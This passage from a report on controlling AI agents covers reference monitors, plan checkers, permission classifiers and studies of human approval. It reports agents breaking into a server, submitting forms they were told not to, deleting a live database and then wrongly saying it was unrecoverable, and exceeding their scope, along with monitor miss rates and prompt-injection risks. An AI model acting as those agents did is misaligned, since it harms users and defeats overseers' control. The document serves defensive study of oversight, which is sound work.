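The university case shows the same limitation. Mythos Preview could honestly have planned at first to run the analysis with the university's tool. It would have decided to break into the server only after it couldn't reach the tool, so the principal could not have found that decision in the first plan. In the statistics project, a plan to get figures from the state agency would have sounded routine. A reader could have objected only if the plan had mentioned the token and the fee.

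Sometimes even a detailed plan would not have been enough. Fortune mentions a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A plan that ended with "stop before submitting" would have been clear and reassuring, but the model would have broken it. Preventing that requires blocking the submission when the model attempts it. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it described. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

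A plan can still include a line such as "if the tool is unavailable, I will stop and ask". The agent may not do this, but a monitor can check whether it did without understanding the agent's reasons. If the tool is unavailable, the agent's next action should be a message to the principal, and any other action is a reason to step in.

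## Checking a plan against its limits by machine

A promise such as "if the tool is unavailable, I will stop and ask" protects the principal only if something outside the model can enforce it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for programmers, recounts a July 2025 incident in which a Replit user repeatedly told a coding agent to make no more changes. The agent then ran a destructive command on the live database, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. The agent was able to do this because the ban was only an instruction, and its credentials still worked on the live database.

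### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a trusted component, separate from the model, that decides whether each action may take effect. Bhatia and Neuman trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The agent proposes an action, the monitor compares it with the limits, and the tool performs only what the monitor approves. Every action must go through the monitor. It must be impossible for anyone, including the agent, to alter, and simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

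A monitor with a rule against changing the live database would have blocked the command on Replit, no matter how the agent interpreted its instructions. But engineers can easily leave some actions unchecked. The lecture points out that when a company's own program calls an outside service directly, the agent's permission prompts never appear, because the call is not one of the agent's tool calls.

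Bhatia and Neuman regard the separation of model and monitor as settled. It is less clear what the monitor should compare each action with.

### The same action after a different history

The simplest monitor checks each of the agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, use a small example to show why this is not enough. An agent is investigating a failed software release. The list permits it to select unreviewed code, record a review, and send real users to the selected code. The monitor would therefore let the agent send users to code that nobody has reviewed, which the task forbids.

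| Step | Safe trace | Drifted trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select unreviewed code | Select unreviewed code |
| 2 | Record a review | Route to production |
| 3 | Route to production | |

The last action is the same in both traces. A checker with no memory bases its decision on that action alone, so it must make the same decision in both. If it allows the action, users in the drifted trace are sent to unreviewed code, and if it refuses, the safe trace cannot finish. A longer or more careful list would not help, because the traces differ only in what happened earlier. A check of the final result would catch the violation, but only after users had received the code.

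Here the monitor would only need to record whether a review had taken place. Agents make this harder by setting themselves new goals as they work. In Zhu and Wang's drifted case, the agent also replaces its original goal with an easier one, "production responds", which it can meet without a review.

### Authorising changes of plan

Zhu and Wang therefore have a program check each change of plan as well as each action. They start from a root contract, which the principal or a trusted policy service approves. It sets out:

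- the sequences of actions the agent may take
- the states that must never occur
- the resources the agent may use
- the obligations it still has to meet
- the conditions for calling the task finished

Under the contract, the agent builds a graph of subgoals. It can add a subgoal, replace one, delegate one to another agent or combine several, but the checker must accept each change before it takes effect. The agent has to submit structured evidence, called a witness, that the new subgoal stays within the contract, and its written explanation of the subgoal does not count as evidence.

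The central test is

K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L.

Here L is the set of sequences the contract permits, t is the trace so far, and t⁻¹L is the set of continuations the contract still allows. K_parent is the set of continuations the parent goal allows, and K_new is the set the new subgoal could produce.

Suppose the contract permits only the safe trace, though the agent may stop early. Once the agent has selected the code, it can only continue by recording a review and then routing traffic. The checker accepts a subgoal with those two steps but rejects one that goes straight to routing, before the agent tries to route anything. Because the checker tests subgoals against what remains of the contract, an agent that replans after a failure cannot regain a permission it has used up or drop an obligation.

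Two subgoals can each be harmless and still cause harm together, for example if one selects new code while the other routes traffic. Before the agent can pursue them jointly, the checker has to go through every order in which their steps could occur. For subgoals with ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ steps, there are up to

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × … × ℓₘ!)

orders. Two subgoals of three steps each have 20, but three subgoals of four steps each have 34,650. The prototype examines at most 4,096 combined sequences. Beyond that it returns "indeterminate", which blocks the change.

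The actions in an accepted subgoal must still pass further checks before they take effect. For each action, the monitor makes a single-use reservation for that exact operation and checks it again just before the tool carries it out. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed in the meantime, the old evidence is no longer valid, and the work stops until the checker authorises it again.

### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

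Their safety theorem covers every action that passes through this process. The agent's trace always stays within the permitted sequences, and no action produces a state that the contract forbids. No subgoal can enlarge the agent's resources or discard an obligation. A second theorem establishes that if the agent properly closes all its goals, the contract's conditions for success hold. Neither theorem promises that the agent will finish. Both depend on several assumptions:

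- Every protected action goes through the monitor, and the tool performs exactly the action the monitor checked.
- The formal description of each action covers its possible effects on everything the contract mentions.
- The sequences listed for a subgoal include everything the subgoal could lead to.
- The checker works correctly.
- No action can slip in between a change of policy, facts or plan and the resulting recheck.
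- The starting goal fits the contract, and the task has only one principal and one contract.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same contract, starting point and tools, but one was benign and the other drifted beyond the contract. They also ran the cases through simpler controls for comparison.

| Control | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state | Drifted cases stopped in time |
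|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 33 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Check of each step's declared purpose | 33 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Check of the final state | 33 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Check of the history and the proposed sequence | 0 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Full mechanism | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Every control let all 48 benign cases finish. Tracking the history was enough to prevent the forbidden states. The full mechanism stopped another 11 cases: five that used resources beyond the contract, five that relied on outdated evidence, and one that combined subgoals without the required evidence. It refused 43 of the drifted cases and sent the other five back for new authorisation.

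Zhu and Wang wrote the 96 cases in the vocabulary that the checker accepts, and the cases have only 25 distinct structures. No language model proposed the plans. The perfect score is good evidence that the program does what the theorem describes, but these cases do not show how often a working agent could express a sensible change of plan in this form. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the median check of a change took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

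### What other checkers inspect

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, focuses on where data comes from. One model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts values from it. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email can therefore change a value, such as an address, but cannot add a step to the plan. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of every value, and applies a policy at each tool call. If Alice's address came from an untrusted document, the policy can block the email. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

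Because CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, it has no natural way to require something that must happen later. It can block a bad email, but it has no call to block if the plan simply leaves out a required step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before it runs. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and possible steps between them, and a model checker, a program that explores all of these paths, tests rules such as

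AG(mail report ⇒ review recorded).

"A" means "on every path" and "G" means "at every point", so the plan must never mail the report without an earlier review. A rule can also use "F", for "eventually", to require that the agent close every incident ticket it opens. If a plan fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can use that path to repair the plan.

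In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. However, CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies on AgentDojo, because the other six depended on facts that are unknown until the agent runs. It therefore leaves CaMeL's own checks in place.

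A monitor can also apply such rules without access to the plan. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels what happens at each point, and a monitor then checks the order of events using temporal logic, the family of logics to which the rule above belongs. This detected violations better than asking a language model to judge the whole record, and even small models used as labellers matched or beat leading models used as judges. Language models became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew, whereas a formal monitor keeps track of relevant events however far apart they are. It can still reach the wrong verdict if a label is wrong.

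*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, which applies temporal rules while the model is still writing a tool call. A solver checks whether the call can satisfy the rules, and if it cannot, the model backs up and tries again. Agents built on closed frontier models followed the rules 80.56% of the time on average without a guardrail and 100% of the time with Agent-C.

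| System | What it inspects | When |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | One tool call, with the source and permitted readers of its data | When the agent makes the call |
| CaMeLoT | The whole written plan, including its branches and loops | Before the first call |
| Alamdari and colleagues' monitor | Labelled events in the model's behaviour | During the work or afterwards |
| Agent-C | The next tool call and the calls before it | While the model writes the call |
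| Zhu and Wang's checker | Each change of plan and each action | Before the change, and again when the action takes effect |

Agents often depart from their first plan, so checking that plan once may not be enough. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by running the program the model wrote, but an agent that can replan needs a check on each new plan.

### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, seems to make it impossible to check plans against their limits by machine. It concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

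Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, apply this to agents. They cite evidence that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation, and then argue as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect verifier could tell, for any agent, whether it will ever exceed its permissions.
2. Take any program M and input w. Build an agent with instructions to simulate M on w, and to delete the system's files if and only if M finishes.
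3. If the verifier calls this agent unsafe, M finishes. If it calls the agent safe, M runs forever.
4. The verifier could therefore decide whether any program finishes. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can do this (the halting problem), so the perfect verifier cannot exist.

The argument holds for arbitrary agents with unlimited memory and time. Shi and colleagues also conclude that fixed access rules cannot govern agents, but this does not follow. If a reference monitor blocks every request to delete the files, they are safe whether or not M finishes. This works even though nobody can predict in general whether the agent will make the request. The theorem also allows a verifier to return "indeterminate" when it cannot decide.

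If a plan is finite and uses a registered vocabulary, a program can check every possibility. In the software example, three actions allow only 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sequences of one to three steps. Zhu and Wang prove that in a finite domain their procedure always stops, and that it accepts a change exactly when the change meets their conditions. CaMeLoT keeps its model finite by treating each loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting. The model may include paths that could never occur, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

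An exhaustive search can even prove that no plan exists, and a principal would want that stronger answer before widening a grant. But *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) makes clear that such a proof holds only for the model the search was given. If nobody has recorded that the local tool can summarise a file in parts, the search could rule out local processing even though it is possible.

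### What stays outside the proof

Zhou and Zhang give a general condition for whether a system enforces a policy P:

α(E) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

E is the set of effects that the system's credentials and rules actually allow, α translates them into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy P permits. A program can check whether α(E) falls within ⟦P⟧ if P and the tool descriptions use a simple enough logic, the translation misses no possible effect, and the tools have no unmonitored way to act. This check does not establish whether P is what the principal wanted.

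Somebody still has to turn the request into formal limits, which raises the difficulties described earlier. CaMeLoT can have a model propose some of these limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. One request was to look through recent transactions and change the password if anything seemed suspicious. The resulting formula required only that changing the password remain possible after the agent had looked through the transactions, so a plan that changed the password every time would also satisfy it.

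The formal limits can also contain mistakes. One of CaMeLoT's rules is meant to require human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. But its formula becomes true once the plan calls the tool that requests approval, whatever the answer. If the security team says no, something else has to stop the agent, because the plan has already passed the check.

Tools can have effects that nobody included in the model. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with approval to mark an invoice as paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, then adds a notification nobody approved. The agent made the approved call and the database reported success, so a monitor that checked only the call would find nothing wrong.

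Their system, EffectMatch, runs the change provisionally and compares the approved changes A with the observed changes E. It accepts the result only if E = A and it can establish that it observed every change. Here E includes the notification, which A does not, so the system undoes both changes before they become permanent. In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every clean run and stopped every incorrect change the researchers tried. The method depends on a database that can hold changes back. If an email or payment has already gone out, EffectMatch can only record the mismatch and stop the steps that depend on that action.

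### Tying an approval to one plan

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. UT Austin recommends that a person approve one exact effect and never a general goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone". The program stores a fingerprint of the request together with the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and a number that works only once. Just before acting, it checks again. For Alice's report, that could work as follows:

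| What the approval records | What the program checks before sending |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint of the report | The file still has the same fingerprint |
| Alice's address | The company directory still lists it as hers |
| The versions of the plan and the policy | Neither has changed |
| The reviewer has passed the draft | The reviewer has not withdrawn this |
| The expiry time | It has not passed |
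| The single-use number | Nobody has used it |

If anything differs, the program should stop and prepare a new request. *WebAgents* (2026), a design for running agents through a web browser, applies the same principle to an agent's software. A "Run Plan" records the exact software package, model, permissions and tools the user chose, and the system does not start if any of these no longer matches the record.

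A request's fingerprint can stay the same even if circumstances change. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a company blocklists a supplier after someone has approved paying it. The payment request still has the right amount and recipient, so its fingerprint matches. The program can catch the problem only if it also checks the supplier's current status. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes such an approval as "authentic yet stale". It recommends combining the final check and the action into an indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them.

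Cryptography can tie an approval to a plan more securely, but it doesn't remove the need for these checks. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype that proves a particular plan satisfies a policy without revealing the private details behind the authorisation. Nobody can reuse the proof for a different plan. But a separate gateway has to check that the proof is fresh, and the prototype does not yet connect the proof to the agent's later actions.

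Some limits also depend on what other agents have done. Zhou and Zhang describe a task that allows only one purchase. An assistant delegates the task to two agents and permits each to buy one item. Both agents can stay within their own limits and still buy two items between them. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the purchase for one agent before either can buy.

Retries create a similar problem. If a purchase times out, the shop may or may not have completed it. A shop can recognise a repeated request if it carries the same identifier, but an agent may react to the timeout by changing the order or trying another tool, so the shop no longer recognises the second attempt as a repeat. Withdrawing the grant stops further attempts but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Until somebody finds out, the system should treat the item as possibly bought.

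Strict approvals also interrupt people more often. UT Austin asks students to consider an agent that is about to publish grades for 120 people when one score changes. If the approval covers the whole file, someone has to approve it again. If it covers only the course and the number of students, the agent could publish a score that nobody approved.

### When a correct halt leaves the user worse off

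In Bhatia and Neuman's rental case, described earlier, the monitor correctly blocked the letting agency's excessive demand for personal data, but the user lost the holding deposit. The assistant had followed the usual order, in which tenants pay the deposit to take the flat off the market before the agency checks their documents. The user could therefore lose money even if every check in this section succeeded. Zhu and Wang's safety theorem would also hold, because it does not guarantee that the task will be completed.

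Checking the whole plan could have given some warning. If the plan included the possibility that the agency would ask for too much, a program like CaMeLoT could find a path on which the assistant pays the deposit and never completes the application. The user could then decide, before paying, whether to take the risk. But someone has to think of that possibility first, and a plan written for a cooperative agency would pass the check.

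Database engineers have long handled failures partway through a task with a method called Sagas, which pairs each step with a compensating action that undoes it if a later step fails. Existing agent systems keep these actions in the workflow plan. Bhatia and Neuman argue that this fails when a task passes to another company. The agency's agent never received the user's plan, only a token that carries its part of the grant. They therefore want the token itself to contain the compensating action, so that an agent authorized to incur a cost also receives the action that reverses it.

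This would be difficult to build. A service can verify many tokens without contacting whoever issued them, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell every agent in a chain that the task has ended. It is also unclear which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy. And a token cannot undo some effects, such as someone having read an email.

Bhatia and Neuman propose a short summary of what the agents have completed, what they have undone, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse, so that the user can decide which loss to accept before the system abandons the task. The monitor can keep blocking the documents while it waits for an answer, but the user may be asleep or offline, and the agency may not hold the flat until morning.

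Bhatia and Neuman also worry that developers who know the system can easily undo mistakes may let agents guess more often instead of asking. They suggest recording every recovery against the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses. Nobody has yet measured whether easier recovery makes developers less careful.

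## Whether people catch overreach when asked to approve actions

Many of the checking programs described so far pass doubtful cases to a person. Zhu and Wang's server does this when evidence is missing, and Progent can do so whenever a policy would grow. These designs assume that the person will notice a problem. The best evidence on whether people do comes from programmers, whose coding agents have long asked permission before running commands.

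Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes this largely to approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

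If only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users' settings are better evidence of how carefully people review. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands through automatically. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

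Some prompts also give people little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

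### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's August announcement includes the largest test of whether people catch such commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

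The testers stopped it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The announcement also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
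|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining auto mode with the testers' review would have helped very little. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They might have done better if they had seen only those few prompts, but the study did not test this.

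People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because even early on the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

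The study has important limits. Anthropic ran it in support of a change to its own product. The testers might have read more carefully if a mistake could have deleted their own work. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often a programmer would catch a dangerous command at work, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

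Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the earlier finding, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

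Yan studied people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants worked under one of three designs:

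- *Approval of every action.* The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- *Model review.* A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant.
- *The user's own rules.* The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
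| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the middle column, the model could only allow an action or pass it on to the participants, and it passed on all seven overreach actions. The participants therefore did all the blocking, so the column does not measure how well a model blocks overreach.

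People with their own rules blocked the least overreach because they had mostly put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Those rules prompted them about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. Yan can't say why this group approved so many. Their "never" rules had already blocked some actions they would probably have refused, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But the group's 39.6% block rate includes those blocked actions and is still the lowest of the three groups.

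Participants had a strong sense of control, and it was about the same under all three designs. A principal's confidence in a permission system is therefore poor evidence that the system stops overreach.

The groups were small, and assignment was only partly random because Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more for the third alone. Among those assigned at random, the 16 people with their own rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. In the full sample, that difference was 20 points after adjustment and held up after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between people with their own rules and those with model review did not.

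People blocked overreach far more often in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants had only 18 short descriptions to read and no task besides supervising the assistant. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they were often reminded that something could be wrong. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use agents at work.

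### What the task covers and what the user will accept

An action can go beyond the task and still suit the user. In Yan's study, the assistant called the airport to confirm a flight without being asked. Under the first design, 30 of 34 people approved the call, but only 7 of 34 let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. Both actions were overreach, but many participants may have been happy for the assistant to make the call.

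Someone who knowingly accepted the assistant's offer of $12 travel insurance extended its authority to cover that purchase. Some approvals in Yan's experiment therefore came from people who wanted the action and others from people who paid too little attention, and the totals don't show how many came from each group.

One comparison that comes closer uses the answers participants gave to questions about similar actions before the simulated day. In the group with its own rules, participants later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of kinds they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to make an exception, but the approvals contradicted what they had said minutes earlier.

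The distinction also affects what a standing rule can do. A person can understand a category well and still be unable to decide every case in advance. In this experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what would come up that day. For spending, "never" would have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride they had requested.

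### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

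Most practitioners (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. A majority (61.7%) would never let an agent see sensitive data. But time pressure can override such habits. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

A rule of thumb like "look harder at deletions" helps only when the request looks risky. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't include.

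Refusals can be just as unclear. An interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences. A system that learns to predict a user's answers, like those described earlier, could otherwise learn from approvals the user gave only to get the work finished.

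### Handing the decision to a classifier

One response is to stop asking people about ordinary actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans in August, and Claude Code's terminal sessions now start in it on every plan. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar move by OpenAI with its coding agent. A separate agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of the coding agent's sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work without doing damage outside.

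In the version Anthropic described in March, auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those in its project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

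The classifier judges whether an agent has authority to act from the user's messages and the agent's actions, without seeing the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" can't cause a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When the engineers included both explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching agents that had gone too far.

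The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In one example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history, which the user had never mentioned.

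*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent should go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the request and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were meant to be hard. But vague requests are common, and they are the ones that most need a check on how the agent interprets them.

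A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can still lack the information it needs to judge an action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. It deletes temporary files in one project but source code in another, because the projects have different configuration files. Neither people nor programs can tell which it will delete from the command alone.

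Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It gives a model a short report of what changed and undoes all the changes if the model rejects them. They tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. In the table, Claude Code's auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier, the same one Caper used.

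| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The third row shows that a strict approver that can't see the effects of commands prevents most of the harm, but also refuses most harmless commands. Caper is limited to commands that the agent runs on a computer. Like EffectMatch, it can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to keep such actions from leaving the sandbox. A malicious program could also run harmlessly while Caper monitors it and cause harm later.

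### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current approval prompts fail, but blame the design, which requires users to do their own work, follow a fast-moving agent and judge each request as an expert. They argue that extended use weakens the skills this requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice at stepping in when a system fails as the system does more by itself.

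Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not show it happening in an agent. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. The mechanism is plausible and resembles how rewarding a model for appearing honest can teach it to hide shortcuts.

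They propose changes to both the software and the workplace:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent completes a unit of work and presents the changes together, so that a reviewer can judge related actions as a whole.
- Programs check whatever needs no human judgement.
- Employers plant known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them, and give a break or more training to those who don't.
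- Reviewers rotate between tasks, and do not personally benefit from approving the work.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They discuss auditing, live monitoring and steering as separate practices.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't be enough, because a tired reader won't study those either, and an explanation can increase trust without justifying it. They concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down. This is a serious practical problem, since many programmers have already switched off their existing approval prompts.

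The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues want the review to include automated checks, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They differ mainly over who should decide ordinary cases. If a classifier decides them, people are less worn down by prompts, but when a hard case arrives they have had less practice and know less about what the agent has been doing. Claude Code's users do reject whole plans more often than individual requests, 39% against 3%.

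### An experiment that could settle it

Anthropic compared a classifier with people using the prompts that Mitchell and colleagues criticise, so the result can't show how people would do with better prompts. To find out, researchers could randomly assign programmers to the current prompts, redesigned prompts, a classifier alone, or a classifier that refers a few cases to a person. They would work on their own projects for weeks, with dangerous and harmless commands planted among the real ones.

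If people with redesigned prompts caught nearly as much overreach as the classifier and kept doing so, that would support rebuilding human review. If they improved at first and then slipped back, that would strengthen the case for classifiers. The researchers would also need to count wrongly blocked actions and test whether people who had relied on a classifier for weeks could still judge the cases it referred to them.

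In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts, but one listed them in order of time and the other organised them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of presentation. Twelve decisions are too few to reveal much about fatigue, though, given that Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how a reviewer's performance changes as the number of prompts grows, but its curve comes from a simulation, and it recommends fitting the model to real reviewers next.

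### Who checks the classifier

Much of the evidence for trusting a classifier comes from the company that sells it, though Anthropic has also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, and after improvements the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another of these tests, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models with no permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. The independent tests by Ji and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues were less favourable, and they covered harder or more specialised cases.

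Real cases of overreach for testing a classifier are hard to collect. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they can't include overreach that nobody noticed. As auto mode replaces approval prompts, employees will refuse fewer actions, and this source of test cases will shrink.

Planted commands can partly replace it. A company could regularly insert known dangerous actions into its agents' work, in a setting where they can't do damage, and count how many the classifier stops. This would also show whether an update had made the classifier worse. The test would work well for a command that erases a database, which almost no user wants. It would work less well for an agent that deletes shared copies of old code after a user asks it to "clean up old branches", because the user may have meant only the copies on their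 own computer. To label that case correctly, the testers would have to ask the user.

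## Whether people can judge a plan or a record of work

Someone who reviews a whole plan makes one decision instead of dozens and can see how the steps fit together. Some evidence suggests that people take this decision more seriously. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, mentioned above, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Plans also need approval less often than individual requests do, so approval fatigue probably matters less.

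However, Anthropic did not report why users rejected the plans, so the 39% figure does not show that users catch plans that exceed the agent's authority. Users could reject a plan for a new web page for many other reasons, such as a missing feature or the wrong programming library. If 10 plans in 100 contained overreach, users could reach a 39% rejection rate by rejecting those 10 and 29 others, or by approving all 10 and rejecting 39 harmless plans.

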